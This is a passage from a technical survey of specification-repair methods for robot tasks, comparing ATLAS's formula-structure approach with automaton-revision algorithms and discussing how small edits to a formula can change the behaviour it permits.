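The practical tools measure closeness by comparing the old and revised formulas or automata directly. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, which learns an LTL formula from labelled runs while obeying extra conditions on the formula's structure. To repair a formula, ATLAS represents the old one as a tree, with each operator linked to its operands. It then looks for a formula that fits the labels, first keeping as many of the old links as possible and then minimising the formula's size.

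In one example, a robot arm had to reach a green region and avoid a red one, written as F green ∧ G ¬red. The designer then wanted it to visit a blue region as well and supplied labelled runs. ATLAS returned F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue, which is the old formula with one clause added.

ATLAS found a suitable formula for all 20 repair problems of this kind, in 37 seconds on average. Neider and Gavran's solver, which listed formulas until it reached a suitable one, solved one of the 20 with a limit of three minutes per problem. The problems were favourable because Zhang and colleagues generated the rejected runs by negating parts of the formula they wanted ATLAS to find.

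Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, repair tasks that are specified correctly but that a robot cannot carry out. In one example, object 2 has to reach a location after object 1, but object 1 must stay away until object 2 is there. Moving both at once would satisfy the specification, but only one object can move at a time. Their program suggested dropping the requirement that object 1 reach the location.

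The specification is an automaton whose transitions carry conditions such as "plate and no fork". The program finds the fewest conditions to delete so that the robot can complete an accepted run. Kim and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so they also give a fast approximation based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. For each point it reaches, the algorithm keeps only the smallest set of deletions found so far. This can miss the best answer, because a deletion counts only once even if the path needs it again, so a larger set early on may lead to fewer deletions overall.

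In one specially built family of graphs, the minimum is always three deletions, but the number the fast algorithm makes grows without limit. On one narrow class of graphs, it never makes more than twice the minimum. In random tests, it made at most a third more deletions than the minimum wherever an exhaustive search finished within eight hours. But that search finished on only 137 of the 200 largest graphs, and the minimum it found was never more than five. The fast algorithm made up to 30 deletions on the full 200, so the comparison probably leaves out the hardest cases.

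A learner could use this method for a misunderstood task by treating the accepted run as the only run the robot can perform. For "bowl only", one deletion is enough. An automaton for the old rule can have a transition for placing the plate and the bowl at the same step, and deleting "plate" from its condition allows the bowl to be placed alone. This removes the plate requirement and keeps the other two. But the method can only loosen a rule, and it ignores runs the teacher has rejected.

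Kim and Fainekos (2014), in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, let the user rate how desirable each goal is, which provides a ranking that can't be derived from logic alone. If the bowl is worth 5 and the plate 3, then after "Put out only one thing" the program keeps the bowl and drops the plate. The program can minimise either the total value of the goals it drops or the value of the most desirable one. These can lead to different choices, since dropping two goals worth 2 each loses more total value than dropping one worth 3, but keeps the more desirable goal. Minimising the total is intractable in general, but minimising the largest single loss can be done exactly in polynomial time.

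### When a small edit is a large change

The main objection to these tools is that similar formulas may permit very different behaviour. Changing G ¬fork to F ¬fork alters one symbol but raises the number of permitted three-step runs from 27 to 63, out of 64 possible runs. The new formula rules out only the run in which a fork is placed at every step.

ATLAS's measure can also favour the wrong repair when a requirement must be dropped. The old formula, (G ¬fork ∧ F bowl) ∧ (¬bowl U plate), has ten links when drawn as a tree. Dropping the plate requirement keeps five of them, whereas bowl ∨ (old formula) keeps all ten. Both repairs accept "plate, bowl" and "bowl only" and reject "plate", so with only those labels ATLAS would choose the longer formula. That formula permits every run that starts with a bowl, even if the robot then adds two forks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ATLAS optimises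 only the form of a formula, not the behaviour it permits. A user can prevent this repair by forbidding ∨, but has to anticipate the problem and know enough logic to write the condition.

Measuring behaviour instead leads back to the single exception, which adds just one run, so the learner gains almost nothing from the correction. AGM revision also does not depend on wording, so it cannot give special protection to a clause that the teacher has read and approved.

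Minimal change makes most sense when applied to whole requirements that a teacher would recognise. The verdict on "bowl only" gives no reason to change the fork or bowl requirements, so the learner should keep them, and the teacher will then find the new rule familiar. How far to loosen "plate first" depends on what the teacher wants, and two more verdicts would decide among the three rules in the table that keep the ban on forks. If the teacher accepts "nothing, bowl", the single exception is too narrow, and the learner can then ask about "bowl, plate". If the teacher rejects that run, a plate is optional but still has to come first. If the teacher accepts it, the learner can drop the plate requirement entirely.
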